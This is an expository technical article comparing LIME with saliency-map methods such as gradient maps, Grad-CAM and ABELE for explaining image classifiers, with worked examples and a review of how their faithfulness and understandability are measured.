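# Saliency maps from deep networks compared with LIME on image classifiers: accuracy and understandability

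## How LIME and saliency maps from deep networks explain an image classifier

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and saliency maps are techniques for showing which parts of a picture led an image classifier to a particular label. An image classifier is a trained model, today usually a deep neural network, that assigns a label such as "Labrador" or "electric guitar" to an image. The network computes that label from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can read the reason for the label directly from them. LIME marks the few patches of the picture that counted most. A saliency map scores the importance of every pixel or region and displays the scores as colours or shades of grey.

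The plain gradient map is the oldest of the methods in this section. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed one with a single backward pass through the classifier. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which treats the classifier as a black box. Later that year, in *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) combined gradients with the network's internal activations to produce a smoother map. Researchers have compared these methods because they can mark different parts of the same picture.

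### What the classifier outputs, and what it means to explain one decision

Many classifiers in this literature learned from ImageNet, a photograph collection whose usual benchmark version has 1,000 categories. For each image such a classifier computes 1,000 scores, one per class, and a higher score means more evidence for that class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If S꜀ is the score of class c, its probability is

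P꜀ = exp(S꜀) / (sum of exp(S) over all classes)

and the label is the class with the highest value. Score and probability can behave differently. The probability of "husky" may rise only because the score of "wolf" fell, while the husky score itself stayed put. LIME normally explains the probability, whereas gradient maps and Grad-CAM normally start from the score before softmax, so the methods differ in what they explain before they differ in how.

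Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, distinguish global explanations, which describe what a model responds to in general, from local ones, which identify the features of one input that counted for or against one output. Both LIME and saliency maps are local. In the simplest case, a feature's contribution is the output's sensitivity to that feature multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and a reference value. A feature therefore contributes only if the output responds to it and its value differs from the reference.

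The designer of a method must choose whether to change pixels or patches, and whether to alter them slightly or remove them completely. Removal also requires choosing what to put in their place. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, place the methods on a spectrum from tiny changes, whose mathematics is well understood, to switching features off entirely, which is closer to what people want to know but depends on the replacement.

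### LIME step by step

LIME first cuts the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring, similar pixels that it treats as single units. A photograph with tens of thousands of pixels becomes a few dozen patches. By default, the LIME software uses quickshift, an algorithm that gives each pixel five coordinates (three for colour, two for position) and groups pixels around the densest spots in that space. A common alternative is SLIC (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering). *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes SLIC as spreading a chosen number of cluster centres evenly over the image, grouping pixels by colour and position, and moving each centre to the mean of its pixels.

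LIME then describes the image as a list with one entry per superpixel, 1 if the superpixel is visible and 0 if it is hidden, so the original image is a list of all ones. It draws random lists and builds an altered copy of the image from each. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed out the hidden superpixels, but the released software by default fills each one with its own mean colour, according to *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). The default settings also hide each superpixel with probability one half and produce 1,000 copies.

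Next, the classifier processes every copy, and LIME records the probability of the class under study. LIME uses the classifier only in this step and needs no access to the network's internals. It is called "model-agnostic" because it works just as well on models that are not neural networks. However, LIME is slow. Ribeiro and colleagues reported about ten minutes per image for Google's Inception network on 2016 hardware.

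LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, because it aims to describe the classifier's behaviour near this image. In the software, the weight depends only on the share of patches that are hidden. A copy with a tenth of its patches hidden gets a weight of about 0.98, one with half hidden gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden gets 0.02.

LIME then fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier on these copies. For images this is normally a linear model, a weighted sum with one weight per superpixel. Its inputs are the switches, not the pixels (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026). Finally, LIME highlights the superpixels with the largest positive weights, usually five of them. It can also show superpixels with negative weights, which count against the class, in another colour.

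Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the image and ξ(x) is its explanation. The function f gives the classifier's probability for one chosen class. The function g is a candidate surrogate from G, a family of models such as linear models or decision trees. The term πₓ measures how close each altered copy is to x. The loss L measures how badly g approximates f on the copies near x, and Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. "Argmin" means the g that minimizes the sum of L and Ω(g).

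For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors,

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of switches. In the 2016 paper the closeness is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance between images and σ sets how quickly the weights fall off. Ω is a hard cap: zero while the model uses at most K superpixels, infinite beyond that. An exact solution under such a cap is out of practical reach, so Ribeiro and colleagues first selected K superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that drives the less useful weights to zero, and then fitted the remaining weights by least squares. The default software uses ridge regression, which shrinks large weights but does not remove any, and leaves the thinning-out to the display.

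The loss L measures surrogate fidelity, which is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the classifier's on the altered copies. It does not depend on whether the explanation marks what a person would have marked. A surrogate that imitates the classifier poorly yields meaningless weights, so *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) reports the surrogate's fit for every image and takes it into account when interpreting each LIME map, whereas many LIME users look only at the highlighted patches.

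In an early demonstration of LIME, Inception's three leading labels for a photograph were electric guitar (probability 0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME fits a separate surrogate model for each class. With the explanation limited to 10 superpixels (K = 10), the one for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which helps explain why the network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one.

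### A worked example with three superpixels

Suppose that a classifier scores photographs for the label "husky" and that one photograph consists of three superpixels: the dog's head, its body, and a patch of snow. Suppose also that the score follows this rule, in which each word stands for 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is hidden:

score = 0.1 + 0.5·head + 0.2·snow + 0.1·head·snow

The body has no influence. The last term is an interaction, which adds a further 0.1 only when the head and snow are both present. In practice, nobody would know the rule, and LIME would have only the scores for the altered copies.

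Three switches allow eight combinations. If all eight count equally, each part's weight in the best linear fit is the average score with that part visible minus the average with it hidden. The four copies with a visible head average 0.75 and the four without it average 0.20, so the head's weight is 0.55. For snow the averages are 0.60 and 0.35, which gives 0.25. For the body both averages are 0.475, which gives 0. The intercept, the surrogate's output when everything is hidden, is 0.075. Each row below covers two copies, one with the body and one without.

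| Head | Snow | Classifier's score | Linear surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden | hidden | 0.100 | 0.075 | −0.025 |
| visible | hidden | 0.600 | 0.625 | +0.025 |
| hidden | visible | 0.300 | 0.325 | +0.025 |
| visible | visible | 0.900 | 0.875 | −0.025 |

For the full photograph, the surrogate predicts 0.875 where the classifier gives 0.9. LIME would correctly rank the head first and the snow second and ignore the body, but it would lose the interaction between the head and the snow. The fit splits their joint bonus of 0.1 evenly, adding 0.05 to the head's own 0.5 and 0.05 to the snow's own 0.2, so a reader of the weights cannot tell that part of each depends on the other patch. A check of surrogate fidelity would not reveal this either, because the linear fit accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the scores.

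Weighting samples by their closeness to the original photograph changes the numbers slightly. With the software's default weighting and no ridge penalty, the same example gives about 0.58 for the head, 0.28 for the snow and almost zero for the body. The surrogate's prediction for the full photograph rises to 0.892. The surrogate fits better near the original and worse far from it.

The loss is mild here because the interaction is small. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 when every part of a certain shape is visible and 0 otherwise. If the shape falls inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a weight of 1. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each gets a weight of roughly 1 divided by 2 to the power p − 1 when LIME counts the perturbed copies of the image about equally. That is one half for two superpixels and a quarter for three. With three superpixels,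 the linear surrogate predicts only 0.5 for the complete image, although the detector outputs 1. LIME still finds the right superpixels, but their weights depend on how the segmentation divided the shape.

LIME can also overstate a superpixel's effect when another superpixel provides overlapping evidence. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, ran LIME on a photograph that the Inception v3 network labelled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. The two most important superpixels, which lay side by side, received weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the top one visible, the probability was 77%. Uncovering the other raised it to only 81%, a much smaller gain than a weight of 0.3 suggested. Each superpixel was informative mainly when the other was hidden, and a single weight per superpixel cannot express that dependence.

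The replacement colour also affected this result, because a LIME weight always depends on how the patches are hidden. Filling a patch with its own mean colour leaves visible edges where neighbouring patches meet, and the outline may be enough for the network to recognise the animal. When Sokol and Flach blacked out everything except the top patch, the leading predictions became Siberian husky (59%) and chihuahua (17%). Replacing a patch of nearly uniform colour with its mean barely changes it, so LIME gives it a weight near zero even if the classifier relies on it.

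LIME cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour, whatever settings are used. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is a property of the whole image, so no list of present and absent patches can express it.

### The plain gradient map

A gradient map replaces the thousand altered copies with calculus. The gradient of a class score lists, for every pixel, how fast the score changes as that pixel's value changes. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, S(I) = wᵀI + b, in which I is the image written as one long list of pixel values and w holds one weight per value. There the size of a weight directly gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image I₀ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient:

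w = ∂S꜀/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Back-propagation, which also computes the network's updates during training, calculates all these values in one backward pass. A colour pixel has three channels, so Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value among the three as the pixel's saliency.

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the gradient with a single pixel. When its red value rises from 232 to 233, the smallest step an ordinary image file allows, the cat score falls from 96.5% to 96.4%. The gradient records this kind of response for every pixel at once. It is exact, but it compares the image with copies that look identical to it, and hardly anyone who asks why an image received its label has that comparison in mind. Importance in the everyday sense has more to do with how the score would change if the cat's ears were missing.

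The absolute value also hides direction, so a pixel that would raise the score if it were brighter looks the same as one that would lower it. The gradient may also be close to zero where the network is most certain, because the output has levelled off and small changes no longer move it. In deep networks, the gradient is noisy as well. Samek and colleagues fed consecutive video frames of a weightlifter to VGG-16, a widely used image network, and followed its output for "barbell". The gradient fluctuated far more quickly than the prediction, and a map built from the gradient fluctuates with it. In practice, the map is often a scatter of bright dots that shows a viewer little more than a rough region.

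### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) avoids much of this noise by stopping partway through the network. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of feature maps. Each feature map is a grid that records how strongly a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel rim, appears at each place in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its patterns are complex enough to correspond to object parts and its grid still preserves their positions, which later layers discard.

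The method first works out how much each feature map matters for class c. It takes the gradient of the class score yᶜ, before softmax, with respect to every cell of feature map Aᵏ and averages over the Z cells of the grid:

αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵢⱼᵏ

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

Lᶜ = ReLU( Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ )

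As a small example, suppose there are two feature maps, each a grid of two by two cells. The first has the value 2 at top left, 1 at bottom left and 0 elsewhere, with weight 0.5. The second has 1 at bottom left, 3 at bottom right and 0 elsewhere, with weight −0.2. The weighted sum is 1.0 at top left, 0 at top right, 0.3 at bottom left and −0.6 at bottom right. ReLU changes the −0.6 to zero, so the finished map is bright at top left, faint at bottom left and blank on the right.

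Selvaraju and colleagues added ReLU because cells with negative totals probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the intended object and located it less accurately. ReLU also removes the evidence against the class along with the negative totals, but reversing the sign of the gradients gives a separate map of the regions that lower the class's score.

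The map is coarse. For VGG-16, the grid has 14 by 14 cells and the input has 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and smooths it, which produces soft blobs. Reading the map this way assumes that each blob sits over the right pixels, but each cell of the last layer draws on a much larger area of the input than the block beneath it. Mucsányi and colleagues note that nothing guarantees a neat correspondence between cells and the pixels beneath them, although the assumption works fairly well for convolutional networks. They consider it doubtful for vision transformers, a newer type of network without the same built-in link between position in the input and position in later layers.

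### Three sources of a deep-network map

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM use the classifier's own gradients and activations, so they require no other deep network and no additional training.

An explainer network can also produce the saliency map. This is a second deep network trained to output maps for a fixed classifier. Training it takes a lot of computation and a large set of images, but it can then produce each map in a single pass. The maps are reliable only if the explainer network has learned its task well, including for images unlike those in its training set.

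ABELE, the method used in two of the comparisons below, explains a classifier with a surrogate model, as LIME does, but uses generated whole images instead of photographs with parts removed. It relies on an autoencoder, a deep network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. ABELE fits a decision tree to the classifier's labels in that compressed space and derives example images and a saliency map from it. Because the autoencoder is the deep network that supplies the map, ABELE doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

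The phrase "saliency map from a deep network" covers methods with little in common. A finding about Grad-CAM may not apply to ABELE, because ABELE does not use the classifier's gradients.

### What each method needs and what its colours mean

| Method | Access to the classifier | Extra training | Work per image | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | queries only | none | 1,000 queries by default, plus a small regression | showing this patch raises the class probability, on average over nearby altered copies |
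| Plain gradient map | gradients | none | one forward and one backward pass | a tiny change to this pixel moves the class score quickly, up or down |
| Grad-CAM | gradients and internal feature maps | none | one forward and a partial backward pass | patterns that support the class are active around here |
| Explainer network | usually gradients, during training | a second network, on many images | one pass of the second network | whatever its training objective rewarded |
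| ABELE | queries only | an autoencoder, on similar images | many queries, plus a decision tree | depends on how the pixel varies among generated images with the same label |

LIME weights and saliency values are not interchangeable. A LIME weight is in units of the classifier's score. In the worked example, the head's weight of 0.55 means that showing the head adds 0.55 to the score on average. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) follows the usual reading of each weight as its superpixel's approximate contribution to the output for the original image. The standard display omits much of this information because it highlights all of the top five patches equally, even if one has a weight of 0.55 and another 0.05.

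A Grad-CAM value has no such unit. To turn the map into colours, software commonly divides by the highest value in that image, so the brightest spot always reaches the top of the scale, however confident the prediction is. Two maps with equally red centres therefore do not necessarily show equally strong evidence. Mucsányi and colleagues object that the scaled value, a position between zero and the image's own maximum, is hard to explain to anyone outside machine learning. The colour scheme also varies. In one figure of the Grad-CAM paper, red marks high values in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks evidence for the class in the neighbouring panels, which come from a test that covers patches of the image.

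Selvaraju and colleagues ran that test on 2,510 images. They covered patches of each image, recorded the change in the network's score, and compared the resulting ranking of regions with Grad-CAM's. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They presented this as evidence of faithfulness, meaning that the map reflects what the classifier used. Grad-CAM did beat guided backpropagation, a sharper variant of the gradient map, which reached 0.168. But 0.254 is still low, and covering a patch is an imperfect test for the reasons the husky photograph illustrated, so the result is mainly evidence that the two procedures measure different things.

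LIME and gradient-based methods pick out similar patches of an image under some conditions. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual image and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. They used LIME's version of the image with all patches hidden as the reference, and summed the values within each patch. For a small network with one hidden layer, the two methods almost always chose the same top five patches, with an overlap of 0.99 (shared patches divided by all patches that either method chose). For Inception v3, the overlap fell to 0.35, or between two and three shared patches out of five, compared with 0.05 for a random choice. Integrated gradients needed 20 gradient computations, while LIME needed 1,000 queries.

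## How accuracy and understandability are measured

Researchers who compare LIME with saliency maps use the word "accuracy" for four measurements. Surrogate fidelity is how well a simple model copies the classifier. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the classifier used, which researchers usually test by removing pixels. Localisation is how well the marked area matches an object that people have outlined. Stability is how little the explanation changes between runs or after small changes to the image. A map can do well on one measurement and badly on another. Understandability needs separate tests because it depends on the reader as well as the map.

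### Surrogate fidelity and stability

For a surrogate that outputs a number, such as LIME's linear model, the usual measure of surrogate fidelity is R²:

R² = 1 − [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)² ]

Here f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's scores over all the altered copies. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the classifier's scores exactly on these copies, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average. The husky example above has an R² of 0.993 when all copies are weighted equally.

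If the surrogate outputs a label, as ABELE's decision tree does, researchers count how often it agrees with the classifier. This measure is coarser because it misses small errors in the score. If "husky" means any score above 0.5, the linear surrogate in the husky example agrees with the classifier on all eight copies despite its small errors. Neither version can compare LIME with Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM has no surrogate.

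A stable method gives the same explanation each time it is run on the same image, and similar explanations for similar images. LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on one photograph can highlight different patches, whereas Grad-CAM returns the same map every time. To measure stability across similar images, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, describe the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the image. Stability is desirable but proves little by itself, since a method that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

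### Deletion and insertion

Most later comparisons test faithfulness with two scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined. For the deletion score, a program ranks the pixels by their value in the map and sets the highest-ranked ones to a constant colour such as black. It runs the classifier on the damaged image, records the probability of the original label, and continues until no pixels are left. The score is the area under the curve of that probability against the fraction of pixels removed:

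deletion = ∫₀¹ P(c | x without its top fraction q of pixels) dq

In the deletion test, a low area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability dropped sharply early on. The insertion test starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good.

Suppose an image has four equal regions, A to D, and the classifier gives the full image a score of 0.9. With n equal steps and scores p₀ to pₙ, the area under the score curve is (p₀/2 + p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁ + pₙ/2) / n.

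| Order of removal | Full image | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2875 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6125 |

For the first row, the sum is 0.45 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.15, and a quarter of that is 0.2875. The map that ranks A first is more faithful by this measure. The second row also gives that map's insertion score if both tests use the same fill. With D, C and B removed, only A is visible and the score is 0.5, the same as after inserting A alone. Adding B, C and D then gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so the insertion area is 0.6125.

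Deletion and insertion use only the order of the pixels in a map, so doubling every value doesn't change the result. LIME gives all pixels in a superpixel the same weight, so whole patches disappear together. The area under the curve also depends on the classifier's confidence. Halving every score in the first row would reduce the area to 0.144 without changing the pixel order, so raw areas from different classifiers are hard to compare. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies remove every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%.

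Petsiuk and colleagues started the insertion test from a blurred image because the sharp edges of an oval region pasted onto a plain canvas can make a classifier report a balloon. In the deletion test, they replaced pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings.

The RISE paper compared its method with LIME and Grad-CAM on ImageNet images, using two common classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. RISE covers an image with thousands of random masks, one at a time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class probability high.

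| Method | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | VGG16 deletion | VGG16 insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.1232 | 0.6766 | 0.1087 | 0.6149 |
| LIME | 0.1217 | 0.6940 | 0.1014 | 0.6167 |
| RISE | 0.1076 | 0.7267 | 0.0980 | 0.6663 |

LIME did slightly better than Grad-CAM on all four scores, but two of the gaps are smaller than 0.002, and Petsiuk and colleagues reported the variation between runs only for RISE. RISE may have led for reasons other than better maps. It used 8,000 masked copies per image on ResNet50 and 4,000 on VGG16, compared with LIME's 1,000, and it builds its maps by darkening pixels, which is also how the deletion test removes them.

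Deletion and insertion scores favour differently shaped maps. For a method that divides the image into a grid, *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that a finer grid gave a sharper map and a better deletion score, while a coarser grid gave a better insertion score. A more spread-out map adds useful secondary detail early during insertion. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) adds that the first steps largely determine both scores. Those steps use images close to the real photograph for deletion but close to an artificial blank for insertion, so both papers prefer deletion.

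### The pointing game

Localisation tests compare a map with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object. One common score is intersection over union, which is the area covered by both the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. The pointing game is a simpler test that uses only the highest point of each map. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) counted a hit if that point fell on an object of the right category. They widened each target by 15 pixels to make the comparison fair to coarse maps. Accuracy is the share of maps that score a hit, calculated for each category and then averaged.

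Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing at the centre of the image does well in the pointing game. On PASCAL VOC07, a standard photograph collection, this scored 69.5%, and the plain gradient map of VGG16 scored 76.0%, only 6.5 points more. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a harder subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. On that subset, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and the gradient map scored 56.8%.

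A high score in the pointing game does not establish that a saliency map is faithful to the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues gave the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A map that correctly marks the road would score worse than one that wrongly marks the car. The pointing game therefore measures plausibility unless there is independent evidence that the classifier relies on the object itself.

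### Giving the explanation back to a network

Shah and Sheppard (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations of Convolutional Neural Network Image Classifications*, tested whether a network can classify an explanation. They trained Inception v3 on photographs of cats and dogs, ran LIME on each test image, and covered everything except the 1 to 25 highest-weighted superpixels. They then gave the covered image to the same network and called the explanation sufficient if the network still classified it correctly.

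The network labelled every whole photograph of a cat or dog correctly. It recognised 85% of the cats from a single superpixel and 95% from 25. It did much worse on dogs when few superpixels were visible, reaching 90% only with 25, which showed about half of the photograph. Results on five kinds of flower varied more. For daisies, accuracy rose from 61% with one superpixel to 84% with 25, compared with 97% for whole photographs. For dandelions, it was 29% with 25 superpixels and 67% for whole photographs. The network labelled roses and sunflowers more accurately from 25-superpixel explanations than from whole photographs, which Shah and Sheppard took as a sign that LIME had filtered out distracting background.

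A second experiment tested whether a new network trained on the explanation images alone could classify whole photographs. The explanations counted as salient if the new network did about as well as one trained on the same photographs with nothing covered. With five superpixels per image, the new network reached an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90% for both cats and dogs, against 97% for the comparison network. Five superpixels were therefore enough to teach a new network to tell cats from dogs, but the original network often misclassified the same explanations, so they did not reliably reproduce its decisions.

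Shah and Sheppard suggested that cats were easier because cat breeds vary less than dog breeds. It may instead be that the network tends to classify largely blank images as cats, so that cat images would often be classified correctly whichever superpixels remained. Shah and Sheppard did not run a control with randomly chosen superpixels, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Blank pixels, ROAR and ROAD

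The same doubt applies to deletion. An image with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the classifier's score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because important evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information had therefore survived, but the original network could not use it. This also weakens Shah and Sheppard's second experiment, since a network can learn a great deal from a random tenth of the pixels.

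Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch, and measures that network's accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than it does after random removal, the removed pixels were informative. They tested five levels of removal between 10% and 90%, training five new networks at each level. On three photo datasets, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine maps from many noisy copies of an image, did far better. Hooker and colleagues tested neither LIME nor Grad-CAM.

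Artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16 showed why retraining can help. The worst possible ranking has the 12 useless features removed first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all the useless features had been removed. But ROAR evaluates the retrained networks rather than the original one. If two regions carry the same information, a retrained network can use the second when the first is removed, even if the original relied only on the first.

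Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, if the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, a good map marks the object and ROAR blanks it out. The new network then learns to classify the image by the position of the hole, so accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the good map a bad score.

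An alternative test, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills each removed pixel with a blend of its neighbours and a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed area hard to detect. It needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. Earlier tests often ranked methods differently depending on whether they removed the most important or the least important pixels first. With ROAD, the rankings from the two orders agreed much better.

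*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both repairs, ROAR and ROAD, persistently favour blurry maps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also suggests this bias in ROAR. Grad-CAM scored slightly better than a method with finer maps, but applying a smoothing filter to the finer maps closed the gap. Grad-CAM's maps are always smooth, so such a bias could help it in a comparison with LIME, whose patches have hard edges.

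### Fake-CAM

Some measures can give an excellent score to an uninformative map. Average drop, a common score for Grad-CAM and related methods, measures how much confidence the classifier loses when the image is multiplied by the map. Poppi and colleagues built Fake-CAM in 2021 to expose this weakness. It gives every pixel the value 1 except one corner pixel, which gets 0. Multiplying by this map leaves the image almost unchanged, so the classifier loses almost no confidence and the score is nearly perfect, even though the map is the same for every image and class.

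Deletion needs a ranking of pixels, and Fake-CAM gives almost all the pixels the same score, so the trick does not work in the same way on that metric. A randomisation test, which scrambles the classifier's weights and checks whether the map changes, would also detect it.

### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how much the removal method affects the result. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", 116 of them for testing. The classifier was a vision transformer, which cuts images into patches and combines them through a mechanism called attention. They compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM but not LIME, and removed patches in four ways: black fill, white fill, fill with the lowest intensity in the scan, and attention masking, which excludes the patch from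 the network's computation.

With black fill, random removal scored 0.355 on deletion and the saliency methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely distinguished them from random removal. Random removal scored 0.512 with attention masking, while Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, a method that combines attention with gradients, both scored 0.336. Poolpol and colleagues attributed the poor result for black fill to how unnatural the filled scans were, and they recommended attention masking.

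According to the paper, the ranking of methods also changed with the fill. The evidence for this is weaker for the top-ranked methods, because although Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout traded places, their confidence intervals overlapped under every fill. The difference between black fill and attention masking is much larger than the difference between these two methods.

A second problem was that Grad-CAM explains one class, whereas some attention maps show what the network attended to regardless of class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of its advantage over the attention maps therefore came from explaining a specific class. A map's appearance was also a poor guide to its score. In the malignant example they showed, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, but the methods'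 deletion scores differed substantially.

The classifier was right on only 57% of the test samples. The comparison is still valid, since a map can be faithful to a poor classifier, but the ranking may not carry over to better ones. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found less sensitivity to the fill in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, where they repeated their tests with blur, noise and other fills and saw consistent trends. They object that standard deletion scores follow a single class, and so cannot show whether a map answers a question such as "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"

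### How deletion scores vary with the classifier's architecture

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, compared four network designs on maps of defects in silicon wafers. They paired each network with an explanation method that suited its structure. For ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer, they used attention rollout, which traces attention through all the layers. They used Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid, and for the convolutional networks ResNet18 and DenseNet121. The first column of scores below averages three training runs, and the other two columns come from one run per network.

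| Network and method | Deletion, zero fill | Deletion, blurred fill | Deletion with RISE maps, zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.700 | 0.096 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.681 | 0.130 |

With zero fill, ViT-Tiny's score was less than half of any other. Random removal gave similar scores for ViT-Tiny (0.480), ResNet18 (0.498) and DenseNet121 (0.508), so lower confidence does not explain the gap. It also means that Grad-CAM on the two convolutional networks was no better than random removal. The gap depended on how well the method suited the network, not on the architecture alone. It nearly vanished when Jia and colleagues used RISE for all four networks, and Grad-CAM on ViT-Tiny scored a poor 0.492.

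The blurred fill changed the order and put ResNet18 first. Zero is the background value in these wafer maps, so zero fill removes a defect cleanly, while blur can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Jia and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score applies to a combination of network, method and fill, not to the method alone.

The study's other measures also gave different rankings from deletion. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 had a chance-level deletion score, but its average stability under small rotations, shifts and noise was 0.891 out of 1, higher than attention rollout's 0.845. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects with outlined defects, ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped best with the true defects (0.244) but had the worst deletion score of the four pairings (0.770). RISE also lost its advantage on this dataset and did worse than Grad-CAM on all three networks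 where the two were compared. The MVTec AD results come from a single training run per network.

### Measuring what people understand

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluation into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, people, often without special expertise, do a simplified version of the task. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people. R², deletion and stability belong to this last level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim consider most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used.

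Studies with people record four kinds of result, and only some of them test understanding.

- Preference: participants see two explanations and choose the better one. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this binary forced choice. It measures appeal, and an attractive map may be unfaithful.
- Rated clarity or trust: participants score an explanation on a scale. Higher trust is an improvement only if the classifier deserves it.
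- Prediction: participants see an image and an explanation and say what the classifier will output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. In a harder variant, counterfactual simulation, participants say what would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.
- Task performance: participants use the explanation to do something, such as finding the classifier's errors, and researchers measure how well they do it.

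In a prediction test, if the classifier is right 90% of the time, a participant who ignores the map and names the object will predict its output about 90% of the time. A fair test includes enough of the classifier's mistakes and a comparison group that sees no explanation. For tests of task performance, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a more demanding baseline, which is how much people improve when other people provide the explanations.

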